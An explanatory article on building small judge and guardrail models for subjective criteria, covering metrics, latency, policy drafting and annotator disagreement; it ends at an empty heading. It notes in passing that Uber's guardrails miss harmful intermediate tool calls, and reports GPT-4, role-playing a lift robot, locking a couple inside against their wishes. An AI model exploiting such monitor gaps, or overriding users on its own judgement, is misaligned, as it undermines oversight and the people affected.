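# Training small judge and guardrail models for subjective safety criteria

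## What judge and guardrail models do

A judge model is a language model or other text classifier that scores or labels text against a criterion, such as "harmful", "helpful" or "rude". A guardrail model is a judge model deployed in a live system, where its verdict can block, change or escalate a message or an action. Companies that run chatbots and AI agents (systems that carry out tasks with software tools) use these models because there is far more text than people could read. *GLiGuard* (Zaratiana, Newhauser and colleagues, 2026) credits Llama Guard, which Meta released in 2023, with starting this line of work. Llama Guard sorts user prompts and chatbot responses according to a list of risk categories.

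A rule can check some criteria, such as whether a reply contains a credit-card number. Reasonable people can disagree about others, and developers teach those partly by example. People label cases, and the model learns to label new cases the same way.

A judge model may have to decide whether a chatbot's reply to a user in distress is dismissive. In an invented case, a user writes that she has failed her exams, that her parents have stopped speaking to her and that she can't see the point of anything. Most people would call a reply dismissive if it told her that everyone fails sometimes and she will feel better tomorrow. A reply with one sentence of sympathy and the number of a crisis line is harder to judge, because some readers would find it responsible and others would find it dismissive, but the judge still has to return an answer.

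### What goes in and what comes out

The judge needs the user's message here as well as the reply, since "you'll be fine" is a reasonable thing to tell someone who has asked about a cold. Most guardrail models accept either a user's message alone or a message together with the reply. Guardrails for agents can also judge actions. *SafePred* (2026), for example, describes a guardrail for agents that operate a computer, and reports that it gets better safety scores than simpler guardrails but processes more text.

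Some judges also receive a policy, the written text that explains how to apply the criterion. Training fixes the categories of WildGuard, an open model from 2024, so a developer who wants different ones must retrain it. Developers can instead train a policy-conditioned judge to apply whichever policy it receives with the item. Mistral AI's *Introducing Shieldstral*, an announcement from August 2026, explains that such a judge is useful because text that is acceptable in a tool for security researchers may do harm on a service for people with mental-health problems.

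What comes out may be a single label. CoPE, a policy-conditioned judge from the company Zentropi, takes a policy and a piece of content and returns one token (the unit of text a language model produces), either 0 or 1, as Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues (2025), in *CoPE*, describe. Other models return a score. Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Shieldstral*, put a yes/no question to the model about each document, for example whether it promotes violence. They then take the model's raw values for the two possible answers, z_yes and z_no, and convert them into a number between 0 and 1:

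s = exp(z_yes) / (exp(z_yes) + exp(z_no))

If the two values are equal, the score is 0.5. If the value for "yes" is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73. Shieldstral counts any score above 0.5 as a violation, though developers can change this threshold.

A judge can also produce an explanation. The gpt-oss-safeguard models write out their reasoning about the policy before they give a label, which helps people review disputed cases. But OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) warns that the reasoning can contain invented material, including language that does not match the policy the model received. Reviewers should not treat it as a faithful account of why the model chose the label.

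*Persona Guardrail* (Pal, Maddireddy and colleagues, 2026) describes two guardrail checks on Uber's customer-facing agents. One runs on the user's request before the agent starts work, and the other runs on the agent's reply before the user receives it. Either check can block. Neither inspects the steps in between, so a harmful tool call that ends in an innocuous reply would get past both. Instead of blocking a dismissive reply, a developer might have the chatbot try again or pass the conversation to a person. OpenAI sometimes runs its internal reasoning judge alongside the conversation, without delaying the reply, and intervenes afterwards if the judge flags something.

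### How developers measure a judge

To test a judge, developers compare its output with reference labels, the labels they have decided to treat as correct. If "positive" means a violation, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a violation that the judge flags, and a false negative (FN) is one that it misses. A false positive (FP) is an acceptable item that it flags, and a true negative (TN) is one that it lets through. Three measures follow:

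precision = TP / (TP + FP)

recall = TP / (TP + FN)

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision is the share of flags that are right, and recall is the share of violations that the judge catches. F1 is their harmonic mean, which stays close to the lower of the two. In Chakrabarti and colleagues' harassment test, GPT-4o, an older general-purpose model from OpenAI, had a precision of 100% but a recall of 17%. The ordinary average of those figures is 58%, but the model's reported F1 was 30%. CoPE's F1 on the same test was 73%, its weakest result in any area.

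Precision also depends on how common violations are. Pal and colleagues report that Uber's guardrail, in production, blocks fewer than 1% of legitimate interactions and lets through fewer than 2% of those it should stop. If the rates were exactly 1% and 2%, and 100 messages in 10,000 should be blocked, the guardrail would stop 98 of them along with 99 legitimate ones, so its precision would be about 50%. On Uber's own benchmark, where close to half the messages should be blocked, precision was 96.3%. Precision on a benchmark with that many violations is a poor estimate of how often a flag will be right in ordinary traffic.

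All of these measures take the reference labels for granted. With a criterion like "dismissive", the people who supply the labels will disagree, and the developer needs to know by how much. Raw agreement, the share of items on which two people give the same label, is misleading when one label is rare. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement that two people would reach by chance if each kept their own rate of flagging but placed the flags at random:

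κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance. Kappa is 1 when agreement is perfect and 0 when it is no better than chance.

In an invented example, two labellers read the same 1,000 chatbot replies, and each flags 100 as dismissive. Both flag the same 60 replies, so each flags 40 that the other does not, and neither flags the remaining 860.

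- Observed agreement: p_o = (60 + 860) / 1,000 = 0.92
- Chance agreement: p_e = (0.1 × 0.1) + (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.82
- Kappa: κ = (0.92 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.56

The two labellers agree on 92% of the replies, even though each rejects 40 of the other's 100 flags. Someone who flagged nothing would still agree with either of them on 90% of the replies, but would have a kappa of zero.

Developers sometimes use F1 for the same purpose, treating one labeller's answers as the reference for the other's. In the example, F1 is 0.6. Chakrabarti and colleagues wanted an F1 of at least 0.9 for the policies in their training data, but they concede that highly subjective categories may not reach it.

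### Why the models are small

A guardrail that can block has to finish before the conversation moves on, so its delay adds to every exchange. *Safety Beyond the Interface* (2026) writes the total delay as

L = T_pf + T_llm + T_rf + 2T_net

where T_pf is the time for the check on the prompt, T_llm the time the chatbot takes to reply, T_rf the time for the check on the response, and T_net the network delay for each check that runs as an outside service. The times add up because the steps cannot overlap: the response check has to wait for a finished response. The paper cites times of 4 to 1,430 milliseconds per turn for different guardrail models. It argues for a rival method, which detects harm from the chatbot's internal states, so it has some reason to dwell on the cost. Still, Uber's engineers set themselves a strict limit for practical reasons: 90% of calls to the guardrail had to finish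 in under 100 milliseconds. They could not meet it consistently with closed models from OpenAI and Anthropic, because of the network and serving overhead, and turned to open models on their own hardware.

The amount of text a judge writes can matter more than its size. Liu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *REALGUARD*, timed a range of guardrail models in one set-up. Five of them, all with about 8 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), compare as follows:

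| Model | What it produces | Time to the label | Extra time for an explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | Label only | 29 ms | – |
| Qwen3Guard-Gen | Label only | 64 ms | – |
| GuardReasoner | Reasoning, then label | 792 ms | None (already written) |
| ThinkGuard | Label, then optional explanation | 38 ms | 1,453 ms |
| RealGuard | Label, with a separate model for explanations | 57 ms | 245 ms |

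Written reasoning did not clearly improve accuracy in this comparison. GuardReasoner averaged an F1 of 83.95% over three safety tasks. Qwen3Guard-Gen, which has a middle label for controversial content, averaged 84.50% when the testers counted that label as safe and 82.82% when they counted it as unsafe.

Latency figures like these are comparable only within one test. Zaratiana and colleagues measured 423 to 486 milliseconds for the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3Guard, roughly seven times what Liu and colleagues found. In the same test, their own 0.3-billion-parameter GLiGuard took 26 to 73 milliseconds. It scores every label in a single pass instead of generating text.

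CoPE has 9 billion parameters, and its developers report a latency below 200 milliseconds on an A100, a data-centre graphics processor. They also say that a model slower than 100 milliseconds cannot filter content in real time, so the published figure does not show that CoPE is fast enough. Zentropi's *CoPE-B-A4B* describes a successor to CoPE that accepts up to 256,000 tokens of input, enough for a very long policy.

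Cost also favors small models. Chakrabarti and colleagues say a frontier model costs cents per call, while platforms make billions of moderation decisions a day. At one cent each, a billion decisions would cost $10 million. They add that moderation brings in no revenue of its own, so moderation teams are short of hardware. Chakrabarti and colleagues report that CoPE runs on one consumer-grade graphics processor. Shieldstral, with 3 billion parameters, runs on one with 16 gigabytes of memory. ROOST, which maintains a community around open safety models, raises a similar concern about judges that reason in writing, which can produce hundreds of tokens per decision.

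How much accuracy a small model loses is less clear. Calvi and colleagues report an average F1 of 84.9% for Shieldstral on text-safety benchmarks, level with the 20-billion-parameter gpt-oss-safeguard. On a test of unfamiliar policies, the larger model scored 94.1% and Shieldstral scored 91.3%. Shieldstral's developers produced these figures and built the policy test.

Uber had much worse results with Qwen2.5-3B, a general-purpose model of the same size as Shieldstral. It was the fastest model the engineers tried, with a median response time of 81 milliseconds, but it blocked between 33% and 51% of legitimate requests. They chose Qwen3-30B-A3B instead, which approved 99% to 100% of legitimate requests with a median response time of 95 milliseconds. That model has about 30 billion parameters but uses only about 3 billion for each token, so it has much of the capacity of a large model but needs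 closer to the compute of a small one. However, it approved 15% of the attacks in a generic adversarial set, compared with 11% for the smaller model.

Training most likely explains the gap between Uber's result and Shieldstral's. The small model at Uber worked from a written description of what to allow and block, while Shieldstral was trained on about 54 million examples. Before that training, its base model flagged no violations in the developers' test. However, when Uber tried a classifier fine-tuned on examples from particular agents, it did well on those agents but worse on new ones.

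A developer can combine models of different sizes. OpenAI uses small, fast classifiers to select which content goes to its slower reasoning judge. It also reports that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard reasoning directly from a policy. For a company with one stable criterion and the means to collect that many labels, a small dedicated judge looks like the better choice on both accuracy and cost.

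### The order of work

To build a judge, the developer first defines the criterion. For the dismissive-reply judge, that means writing down, as fully as possible, what counts as dismissive. People then label real or realistic replies, and their disagreements often lead the developer to revise the definition. The developer sets aside some of the labelled replies as an evaluation set, used only for testing, and trains the model on the rest. Release usually happens in stages. At Uber, a new version of a guardrail's policy must first pass tests on clear cases, attacks and samples of live traffic, and then a human review. It next runs in "shadow mode", where it judges real messages without affecting them, and then goes live for a limited share of traffic. After release, reviewers examine suspected mistakes, and the developer changes the labels, the policy or the model. Uber mostly rewrites the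 policy rather than changing the model.

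## Why helpfulness and harmlessness are hard to define in writing

Before asking people to label replies as dismissive, a developer has to decide how much to tell them about what the word means. One option is to tell them very little. In 2022, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected people's choices between pairs of chatbot replies to train a helpful and harmless assistant. They largely let the crowdworkers (people paid by the task) decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They hoped that varied data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would be about as useful as a smaller dataset checked more carefully, according to a passage quoted in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion* (Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues, 2025).

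This approach meant that Anthropic did not have to define harm. But without a definition, a developer has no firm basis for calling a label wrong, and a judge trained on the labels learns a blend of standards that nobody has written down. The alternative is to write a definition, which is harder than it looks.

### Drafting a rule for "dismissive"

Consider again the invented user who has failed her exams, whose parents have stopped speaking to her and who can't see the point of anything. A first draft of the rule might be:

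> A reply is dismissive if it tells the user that their problem is not serious.

This covers the reply that everyone fails sometimes and she will feel better tomorrow. But it's easy to find replies that it gets wrong:

- A man is terrified because his heart skipped a beat after three coffees. The reply tells him that this is usually harmless, explains why, and lists the symptoms that would need a doctor. The rule counts the reply as dismissive, though most readers would find it kind.
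- The student receives the reply "Sorry to hear that. Here are five tips for your resits." Nothing in it denies that her problem is serious, so it passes. It also ignores her parents and the most worrying thing she wrote.

A second draft could deal with both:

> A reply is dismissive if it tells the user their problem is not serious without giving a reason specific to their situation, or if it leaves out any problem the user mentioned.

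The exception for specific reasons correctly allows the reply about the heartbeat. It also allows "Your parents will come round, since they paid for your course", which gives a reason specific to the student but still dismisses her worry. The developer could require *good* reasons, but then the judge would need to know some cardiology and something about the student's parents.

The requirement to cover every problem correctly flags the five tips, but it also flags a good reply to someone who describes a terrible month and then asks only for the resit deadline. A chatbot could also meet the requirement by listing the student's three problems back to her before giving the same five tips, which she might well find worse.

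The exception should improve precision but lower recall somewhat, and the added requirement should do the reverse. Both repairs make the policy longer and add words, such as "specific" and "leaves out", that annotators can interpret differently.

### Open texture, rules and standards

Lawyers have had this problem for much longer. In *The Concept of Law* (1961), the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart called it the "open texture" of rules. His best-known example is a rule that bans vehicles from a park. The rule clearly covers an ordinary car, but it may or may not cover roller skates or a child's electric toy car, and studying the word "vehicle" won't settle the question. Hart argued that drafters cannot avoid such cases because they don't know every combination of facts that will arise, and so haven't decided what they would want in the ones they didn't imagine. Whoever applies the rule to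 the toy car has to make a choice the drafters never made, between quiet in the park and the child's fun.

The student's case is similar. Whoever wrote the first draft had considered replies that minimise a problem, but not replies that skip it.

Lawyers also distinguish between rules, which settle most of a question in advance, and standards, which leave the decision to whoever applies them. "Do not drive faster than 50 km/h" is a rule, and "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. For the dismissive-reply judge, "give the number of a crisis line whenever a user mentions suicide" is a rule and "take the user's distress seriously" is a standard. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) describes a trade-off in which rigid rules are harder to adapt, while broad standards may work better in unforeseen situations but take more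 work to interpret and enforce.

They add that a standard works only as well as the institutions around it. Courts follow earlier decisions, higher courts correct lower ones, and legislatures leave records of what they meant. American courts can also strike down a law for being too vague, as the Supreme Court did in 1971 with a Cincinnati ordinance against "annoying" assemblies. "Annoying" is about as precise as "dismissive". An AI developer who gives a model a list of principles usually has none of these safeguards, but could build some of them, for example by keeping a file of decided cases for annotators to follow.

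### Vague words

Some of the difficulty comes from the words themselves. To measure it, He and colleagues used 56 principles adapted from the published constitution of Anthropic's Claude models. Anthropic introduced this kind of document with Constitutional AI, a training method in which a model critiques and compares replies according to written principles. The researchers gave five open models, each with 27 to 70 billion parameters, one principle at a time and had each model decide whether replies in real chatbot conversations complied with it.

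To measure disagreement they used entropy:

D = −Σ P(y) log P(y)

P(y) is the share of judges that returned verdict y, and the sum is over the possible verdicts. With two possible verdicts and base-2 logarithms, D is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when they split four to one, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

For 20 of the 56 principles, at least one model gave a different verdict from the others on more than half of the conversations. For two of those principles, this happened on more than 85% of conversations. One concerned recognising a right to universal equality and fair treatment, and the other required a reply to "indicate a desire solely for humanity's benefit". A single differing verdict counts as disagreement, so the models weren't necessarily evenly divided. Still, a developer who chose a different model as judge would often have got a different verdict from the same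 text.

Part of the variation came from how broadly the models read the principles. "Harm" can mean only physical injury, or it can include hurt feelings and a damaged reputation. Most of the models leaned towards broad readings overall, but on a few principles, including one about avoiding toxicity, racism and sexism, most leaned towards narrow ones. For the five principles with the most disagreement, He and colleagues then gave all five models the same instructions on how to interpret them. They tested twelve instructions based on legal practice, such as keeping to the literal words or following the purpose of the rule. Giving no instruction produced the highest entropy, or close to it, on all five principles, but only a few of the twelve instructions helped with the principle about humanity's benefit. A policy for a judge model may therefore need to explain how to read it as well as what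 it forbids.

The researchers also tried changing the principles. One model, Qwen2.5-32B, applied each principle under all twelve instructions, which made it stand in for twelve readers. A smaller model proposed new wordings, and the researchers selected those that reduced disagreement. They tested the results on 5,000 conversations that they had kept out of the process:

| Original requirement | Entropy | New requirement | Entropy |
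|---|---|---|---|
| "Discourage and oppose" torture, slavery and cruelty | 0.265 | "Not promote or condone" them | 0.027 |
| "Respect" everyone's privacy, property and other rights | 0.345 | "Not infringe upon" them | 0.096 |
| "Respect" freedom of thought, expression and religion | 0.317 | Contain nothing that "violates" it | 0.051 |
| "Minimize overall threats to humanity" | 0.413 | "Prioritize actions that reduce global risks and harm to humanity" | 0.033 |
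| "Minimize long-term risks for humanity" | 0.337 | "Prioritize actions that reduce long-term risks to humanity" | 0.016 |

For scale, an average of 0.413 is what a panel of twelve would produce if exactly one reader dissented in every conversation.

These reductions are large, but the principles may not have become clearer. The first three revisions turn a duty into a prohibition. Most chatbot conversations have nothing to do with torture, and it's hard to say whether a reply about spreadsheets "opposes" torture, though it plainly doesn't promote it. So some of the improvement probably comes from dropping the duty. A neutral account of Roman slavery arguably breaks the original principle and satisfies the new one, although most of the seven people who reviewed the changes saw no substantial shift in meaning.

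Disagreement almost vanished with the last two revisions, even though "prioritize actions that reduce" is no more precise than "minimize" to a human reader. The experiment may have found wordings that make Qwen2.5-32B answer uniformly, which would not help people or other models much. He and colleagues caution that greater consistency does not guarantee a match with what the rule's author intended.

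### Context

A precise rule can still give the wrong answer, because the right answer may depend on facts that the rule leaves out. For example, a rule that says to give a crisis-line number is clear. But if a student has already written that she called the line last night and gave up after forty minutes on hold, a reply that repeats the number follows the rule while ignoring what she said.

Separate policies deal with part of this. *SGM* (Fatehkia, Altinisik and Sencar, 2025), which describes a system for building moderation filters from a developer's own specifications, gives the example of an educational platform that restricts topics for students but allows them for instructors. A developer knows about that difference in advance and can write two policies. Differences between conversations are harder to plan for. The drafter can add "unless the user has already tried it", then exceptions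 for users in countries where the number doesn't work and for users who are quoting a song, but some further fact will always matter. Fatehkia and colleagues accept that goals based on cultural, contextual or subjective norms are hard to express formally, and train their filters on generated examples.

Some of the relevant facts are not in the conversation. The judge can't verify whether the user is joking or whether her parents really have stopped speaking to her, and better-written criteria wouldn't change that.

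### Conflicting goals

Developers usually want a reply to have several qualities, and sometimes these conflict. A short reply that gives the student a crisis line number gets her to trained help quickly. A longer one that asks about her parents is warmer but may delay that help. Defining "safe" and "warm" more exactly won't settle which matters more here.

In an example from He and colleagues, GPT-4 played a robot operating a lift under Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to injure people or to let them come to harm through inaction. The city was in lockdown because of a deadly virus, and a couple who seemed not to know this wanted to go to the lobby. GPT-4 locked them in the lift for their own safety. When it was later told that some time had passed, it let them out, on the grounds that keeping them there now risked more harm than good. The laws include no rule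 for weighing infection against confinement, so GPT-4 had to decide how much weight to give each.

Buyl and colleagues measured how often this happens with ordinary chatbot data. They used 21 principles that had served as starting points for a public consultation on chatbot rules. For each pair of replies, GPT-4o decided which reply better followed each principle, or chose neither. The researchers called the result consensus if at least one principle favoured a reply and none favoured the other, conflict if principles favoured different replies, and indifference if no principle favoured either.

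Conflict occurred in only 15% to 20% of pairs, but indifference also leaves the annotator without guidance. Buyl and colleagues point out that the two are linked. A developer can reduce conflict by making principles more specific, but then more cases fall under none of them. Adding principles to cover those cases tends to bring the conflicts back.

Buyl and colleagues also checked the human labels. Even when the principles agreed on which reply was better, people had chosen the other one in 28.9% of cases in the harmlessness part of Anthropic's data, for which Bai and colleagues had left the terms undefined. In a second dataset, PKU-SafeRLHF, the figure was 14% when people judged safety and 20% when they judged helpfulness. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which seems too strong. They chose the 21 principles themselves because neither dataset came with a full list, so an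 annotator may have had a good reason that isn't among them. GPT-4o also had to interpret each principle, and they acknowledge that applying even "reject cruelty" takes some judgement. Careless labelling could explain some of the gap too, and the figures don't show how much each cause contributed.

For each pair of principles, the researchers counted how often the human label matched one when the two conflicted. In Anthropic's data, the label usually matched the principles of rejecting cruelty and avoiding racism and sexism, and usually went against those of being helpful and being obedient. No principle matched the label in every conflict, so a policy that ranked the principles in a fixed order would sometimes disagree with the annotators, whatever the order.

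Labelled examples seem to convey these priorities. Buyl and colleagues fine-tuned two reward models (judge models whose scores developers use to train a chatbot) on the human choices, and worked out how each model ranked the principles. On Anthropic's data, the reward models put 14% and 21% of pairs of principles in the opposite order from the human annotators. For general-purpose models without that fine-tuning, the figures were 35% for GPT-4o, 37% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 53% for DeepSeek-V3. The advantage was smaller on PKU-SafeRLHF, where DeepSeek-V3 matched the reward models at 16%. This is some of the better evidence for teaching a judge by example, although the general-purpose models are now old and the margins of error are several percentage points.

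### Standards that people discover by judging cases

Developers can struggle to write down what they want, but often they don't know what they want yet. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira et al., 2024) named this problem "criteria drift". People need criteria to grade outputs, but they work out their criteria by grading outputs.

They observed it while testing EvalGen, a tool that helps developers build automatic checks for a language model's output. EvalGen suggests criteria, which the user can edit. It generates several candidate checks for each criterion, some as code and some as prompts for a judge model, while the user marks a sample of outputs good or bad. It then selects the checks that best match the user's marks.

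Nine practitioners who had built products on language models each used the tool for up to 40 minutes while thinking aloud. The task was to pick out up to three well-known people or things from each of 100 tweets and describe them in a sentence. This task is much more clear-cut than deciding what is dismissive.

Their criteria still changed. Five of the nine participants wanted to add criteria when they saw a kind of bad output they hadn't expected, and the same five reinterpreted criteria they already had. For example, two participants started with the criterion that every extracted item should be a proper noun. At first they marked an output as bad if it contained a single exception, but after seeing more outputs, they wanted to require only that most of the items be proper nouns.

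The instructions told the model not to extract hashtags, and all nine participants had a criterion to that effect, but two of them interpreted it differently. One thought a tweet containing "#Nike" should not yield Nike at all, while the other wanted Nike without the hash sign. EvalGen gave both of them the same code, which looked for the hash character, and its results matched the second participant's grades but not the first's. A third participant, who had run into the same question, said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it."

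The marks were sometimes unreliable. One participant twice marked an output as bad to be consistent with earlier marks, despite not thinking it was bad. When asked whether the finished checks matched their marks, the nine participants gave scores from 1 to 6 on a seven-point scale, with a median of 4.

The study was small and its session short, and it doesn't report how many marks would have changed or by how much. The criteria might have settled after another hour, but Shankar and colleagues doubt it, because the participants were adapting their criteria to one model's behaviour, so a new model or prompt could start the drift again. They compare the process to teachers revising a marking scheme as they discover what students get wrong.

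That comparison doesn't settle whether the standard really changes or whether people are just reacting to what is in front of them. The disagreement over "#Nike" seems to have revealed that the instruction had two meanings all along, and a developer should want to keep changes that come from such discoveries. The move from "all" to "most" proper nouns looks more like participants relaxing the standard because the model kept falling short, which should make a developer suspicious.

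A later study, *Designing Staged Evaluation Workflows for LLMs* (Szymanski, Gebreegziabher and colleagues, 2026), gives some grounds for that suspicion. It collected criteria from experts and lay users in nutrition and mathematics teaching, and from five language models. Each source wrote criteria twice, first after seeing only the prompt and again after seeing the outputs. The study confirmed that criteria drift between the stages. It also found that the criteria from different sources became more alike in the second stage, because all the sources now wrote about features present in the output. Experts had often written their fact-based criteria, which aimed to prevent misconceptions and had longer-term value, from the prompt alone.

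Szymanski and colleagues warn that relying only on language models to write the criteria could reinforce errors in the outputs and fit the criteria too closely to flawed responses. People face a similar risk. If no reply in the first batch mentions the student's parents, annotators may never think to require it.

To test which kind of change has occurred, the developer could keep the criteria people wrote before seeing any replies, let them grade replies and revise the criteria, and then have them apply both versions to replies from a different chatbot. If they still prefer the revised version, they have probably learned something about their own standard. If they go back to the original, they were probably adjusting to the first chatbot.

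### Can a policy leave no room for judgement?

Chakrabarti and colleagues, who developed CoPE, are more optimistic about written policies. They argue that frontline reviewers make most of the human decisions on a large platform and mostly aren't allowed to use discretion, because nobody could coordinate the discretion of hundreds or thousands of people. Policies for these reviewers are therefore meant to be "black and white codes" that depend as little as possible on any one person's judgement. Training CoPE also requires such policies, since a vague one would let the model fall back on general impressions of what seems offensive.

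They do this partly by limiting what a policy can cover. Each of their policies has a yes/no answer, consists of definitions, inclusions, exclusions and borderline examples, and avoids anything that depends on an author's intentions or on whether a claim is true. They consider a ban on "offensive content about protected groups" too vague, and contrast it with a ban on calls for violence that lists the groups and defines violence.

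They also find ambiguities by having a language model rephrase a policy without changing its meaning. An AI labelling system then applies both versions to the same content. Where the labels differ, people examine the case and revise the policy, and the process repeats until the two sets of labels match with an F1 above 0.9. A developer could do this with the "dismissive" policy in an afternoon, and it would probably show that words like "specific" are ambiguous.

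This procedure doesn't establish that the finished policy is unambiguous. Chakrabarti and colleagues define a clear policy as one that independent people apply in the same way, but the procedure compares how one AI system applies two wordings. If the system misreads both wordings in the same way, the labels match and nobody reviews the case. Even at an F1 of 0.9, if both versions flag the same number of items, one in ten of the items flagged under each version is not flagged under the other.

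Their approach still has several advantages. When a policy settles most cases, different reviewers will usually treat users alike, and a user who appeals can see which clause applied. The developer can also tell whether the judge has made a mistake, which is difficult when reviewers disagree. Hart thought that lawmakers should not even aim for a rule detailed enough to settle every case in advance, because it would bind them to answers for situations they could not foresee. That objection is weaker for a moderation policy than for a statute, because a company can edit its policy in a day. Chakrabarti and colleagues also suggest that spelling out a criterion may be useful in itself, because it stops people from relying on judgements they only assume they share.

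A clearer rule can fail to cover what the developer was originally concerned about. The ban on calls for violence is clearer than the ban on offensive content mainly because it covers much less. It would allow a post that compares an ethnic group to vermin without calling for violence. That may be the right policy for some platforms, but it's a different policy, and high agreement among reviewers doesn't show that the platform wanted it.

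Reviewers can apply a code with perfect consistency even when its fidelity is low. Suppose that most users would find 100 replies in a sample dismissive, but a strict code counts a reply as dismissive only if it contains a listed phrase, such as "it's not a big deal". The code flags 60 of the 100, plus 5 harmless replies. Two careful reviewers who apply it will agree on every item, so their kappa is 1, but the code's recall against users' judgments is 60%. A test that takes its reference labels from the code would not reveal the 40 dismissive replies that the code missed.

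Chakrabarti and colleagues concede that their approach may not suit every criterion, and they don't know whether CoPE's weak result on harassment reflects inconsistent data or the difficulty of the subject. The platforms they describe also leave room for discretion, since their policies often specify when reviewers should pass a case to specialists, who can consider what the platform actually wants. A strict code is easier to defend when somebody handles the cases it gets wrong, and a guardrail that blocks replies automatically may have nobody to do that.

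For narrow, high-volume harms such as drug sales, the consistency gained from rules is probably worth the loss in fidelity. For "dismissive", a mixed policy seems better. The developer can write rules for the clear parts, such as replies that mock the user or ignore a mention of suicide, and keep a general standard for the rest, with decided cases that show how to apply it. To check fidelity, the developer can ask people who have not read the policy whether each reply is dismissive, then compare their answers with the labels assigned under the policy. If these often differ, the policy needs revision, even if everyone who applies it agrees on the labels.

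## Collecting human labels and interpreting disagreement

People may label the same reply differently depending on whether they are asked if it is dismissive or if it breaks a policy on dismissive replies. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, call the first approach descriptive annotation and the second prescriptive annotation. In descriptive annotation, annotators are encouraged to use their own judgement, so the labels resemble the results of a detailed opinion survey. In prescriptive annotation, they are asked to put their opinions aside and apply written guidelines, which suits a company that wants a judge to enforce its own policy.

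### Opinions and policies

To compare the two, Röttger and colleagues randomly divided 60 annotators into three groups of 20. Every group labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful.

| Group | Question and instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptive | "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Prescriptive | "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
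| Control | The prescriptive question, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa extends the idea behind Cohen's kappa to more than two annotators. In one experiment, detailed guidelines raised agreement a great deal, but a short definition didn't help. The control group, which received only the short definition, disagreed about as much as annotators who gave their personal opinions, and on broadly the same posts. A developer who writes a two-sentence definition of "dismissive" and asks annotators to apply it will probably collect opinions without realising it.

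Röttger and colleagues think most dataset creators never chose between applying one policy and surveying annotators' opinions, so their labels don't do either properly. When annotators are applying a policy, a disagreement shows that somebody misapplied the guidelines or that the guidelines are inadequate, and the developer should find out which. In an opinion survey, a disagreement may be a sincere difference, so a low kappa doesn't show that the annotators did poor work.

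Both approaches take a lot of work. Guidelines take expertise to write and time to learn, and Facebook's moderators had 300 pages of them in 2021. An opinion survey needs many people for each item. Röttger and colleagues mention a study that collected toxicity labels from 641 annotators, but for only 15 texts. For the dismissive-reply judge, it seems sensible to label most replies under the policy and survey opinion on only a small sample, to check how well the policy reflects people's opinions.

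### Listing features and judging violations

A developer might try to make the task more objective by splitting it into separate questions. Annotators would say whether the reply plays down the problem, whether it ignores something the user mentioned, and whether its advice is generic. A program would then count the reply as a violation if any answer was yes. Balagopalan, Madras and colleagues (2023), in *Judging facts, judging norms*, found that this procedure gives harsher verdicts than asking people directly whether a rule has been broken.

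The researchers invented four codes: a dress code, a school meal policy, a rule about dogs in an apartment building, and guidelines for online comments. Each code prohibited three features, such as high sugar content in a meal. For each code, 20 people labeled each of 2,000 images or short texts in each of two conditions. In one condition, people never saw the code and said only whether each feature was present. In the other, people read the code, said whether the item broke it, and then ticked the features that justified their answer.

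The feature questions produced more violations in all four settings, although the two procedures should logically give the same result. On average, the share of people whose answers amounted to a violation was less than 8 percentage points higher for clothing and comments, and 15 to 20 points higher for meals and dogs. For 11 of the 12 features, people were also less likely to tick the feature when they were judging a violation. The gap between the two conditions was larger for contested items. Among meals on which at least 20% of annotators dissented, 63% received significantly different labels in the two conditions, compared with 38% of all meals.

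Balagopalan and colleagues checked several explanations for the gap. The gap remained when they told the people listing features what the labels were for, such as finding "healthy and wholesome" meals. Asking about compliance instead of violation made no significant difference, and neither did asking for the features before the verdict. They suggest that people give the benefit of the doubt when a mistake could harm someone, and are less careful when they are only describing a picture. This explanation fits the results, but they didn't test it directly.

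When tested against people's direct verdicts, models trained on feature labels were less accurate and raised more false alarms than models trained on direct verdicts. On average, the loss of accuracy was about as large as the loss from adding 20% to 40% noise to the training labels. For online comments, switching a small language model's training labels from features to direct verdicts improved its accuracy by 5.5%, while keeping the feature labels and using a larger model improved it by 2.1%.

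These rules were simple and fictional, and all the annotators came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk, so the gap may be smaller or larger for a real policy. A developer worried about missed harm may prefer the harsher labels, but it would be better to choose that strictness deliberately than to get it by accident from the questionnaire's design. Balagopalan and colleagues also point out that, under Röttger's prescriptive question, annotators still classify a post rather than judge whether it breaks a rule. The safest wording for a guardrail is therefore "Does this reply break the policy?", followed by a list of reasons to tick.

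### Three causes of disagreement

Annotators will disagree even when the question is right. Suppose 20 people apply the "dismissive" policy to this reply to the student who failed her exams: "That sounds hard. What were you hoping to do next year?" Eight of them flag it. One of the eight misread the task and labelled the student's message, which is worrying, instead of the reply. Another thought the policy's clause about leaving out a problem covered a reply that opens with a question. A third believes that a chatbot should always ask about suicide when someone can't see the point of anything, whatever the policy says.

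*Understanding Annotator Safety Policy with Interpretability* (Oesterling, Ren and colleagues, 2026) calls these causes operational failure, policy ambiguity and value pluralism. They need different remedies, but all eight labels look the same in the data. The developer could ask the annotators to explain their labels, but this takes time, and people often can't report accurately why they made a decision. Oesterling and colleagues tried to infer the reasons from the labels instead. For each annotator, they built an Annotator Policy Model, a small model that predicts the person's labels from the contents of the text and is simple enough for people to read.

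### How an Annotator Policy Model works

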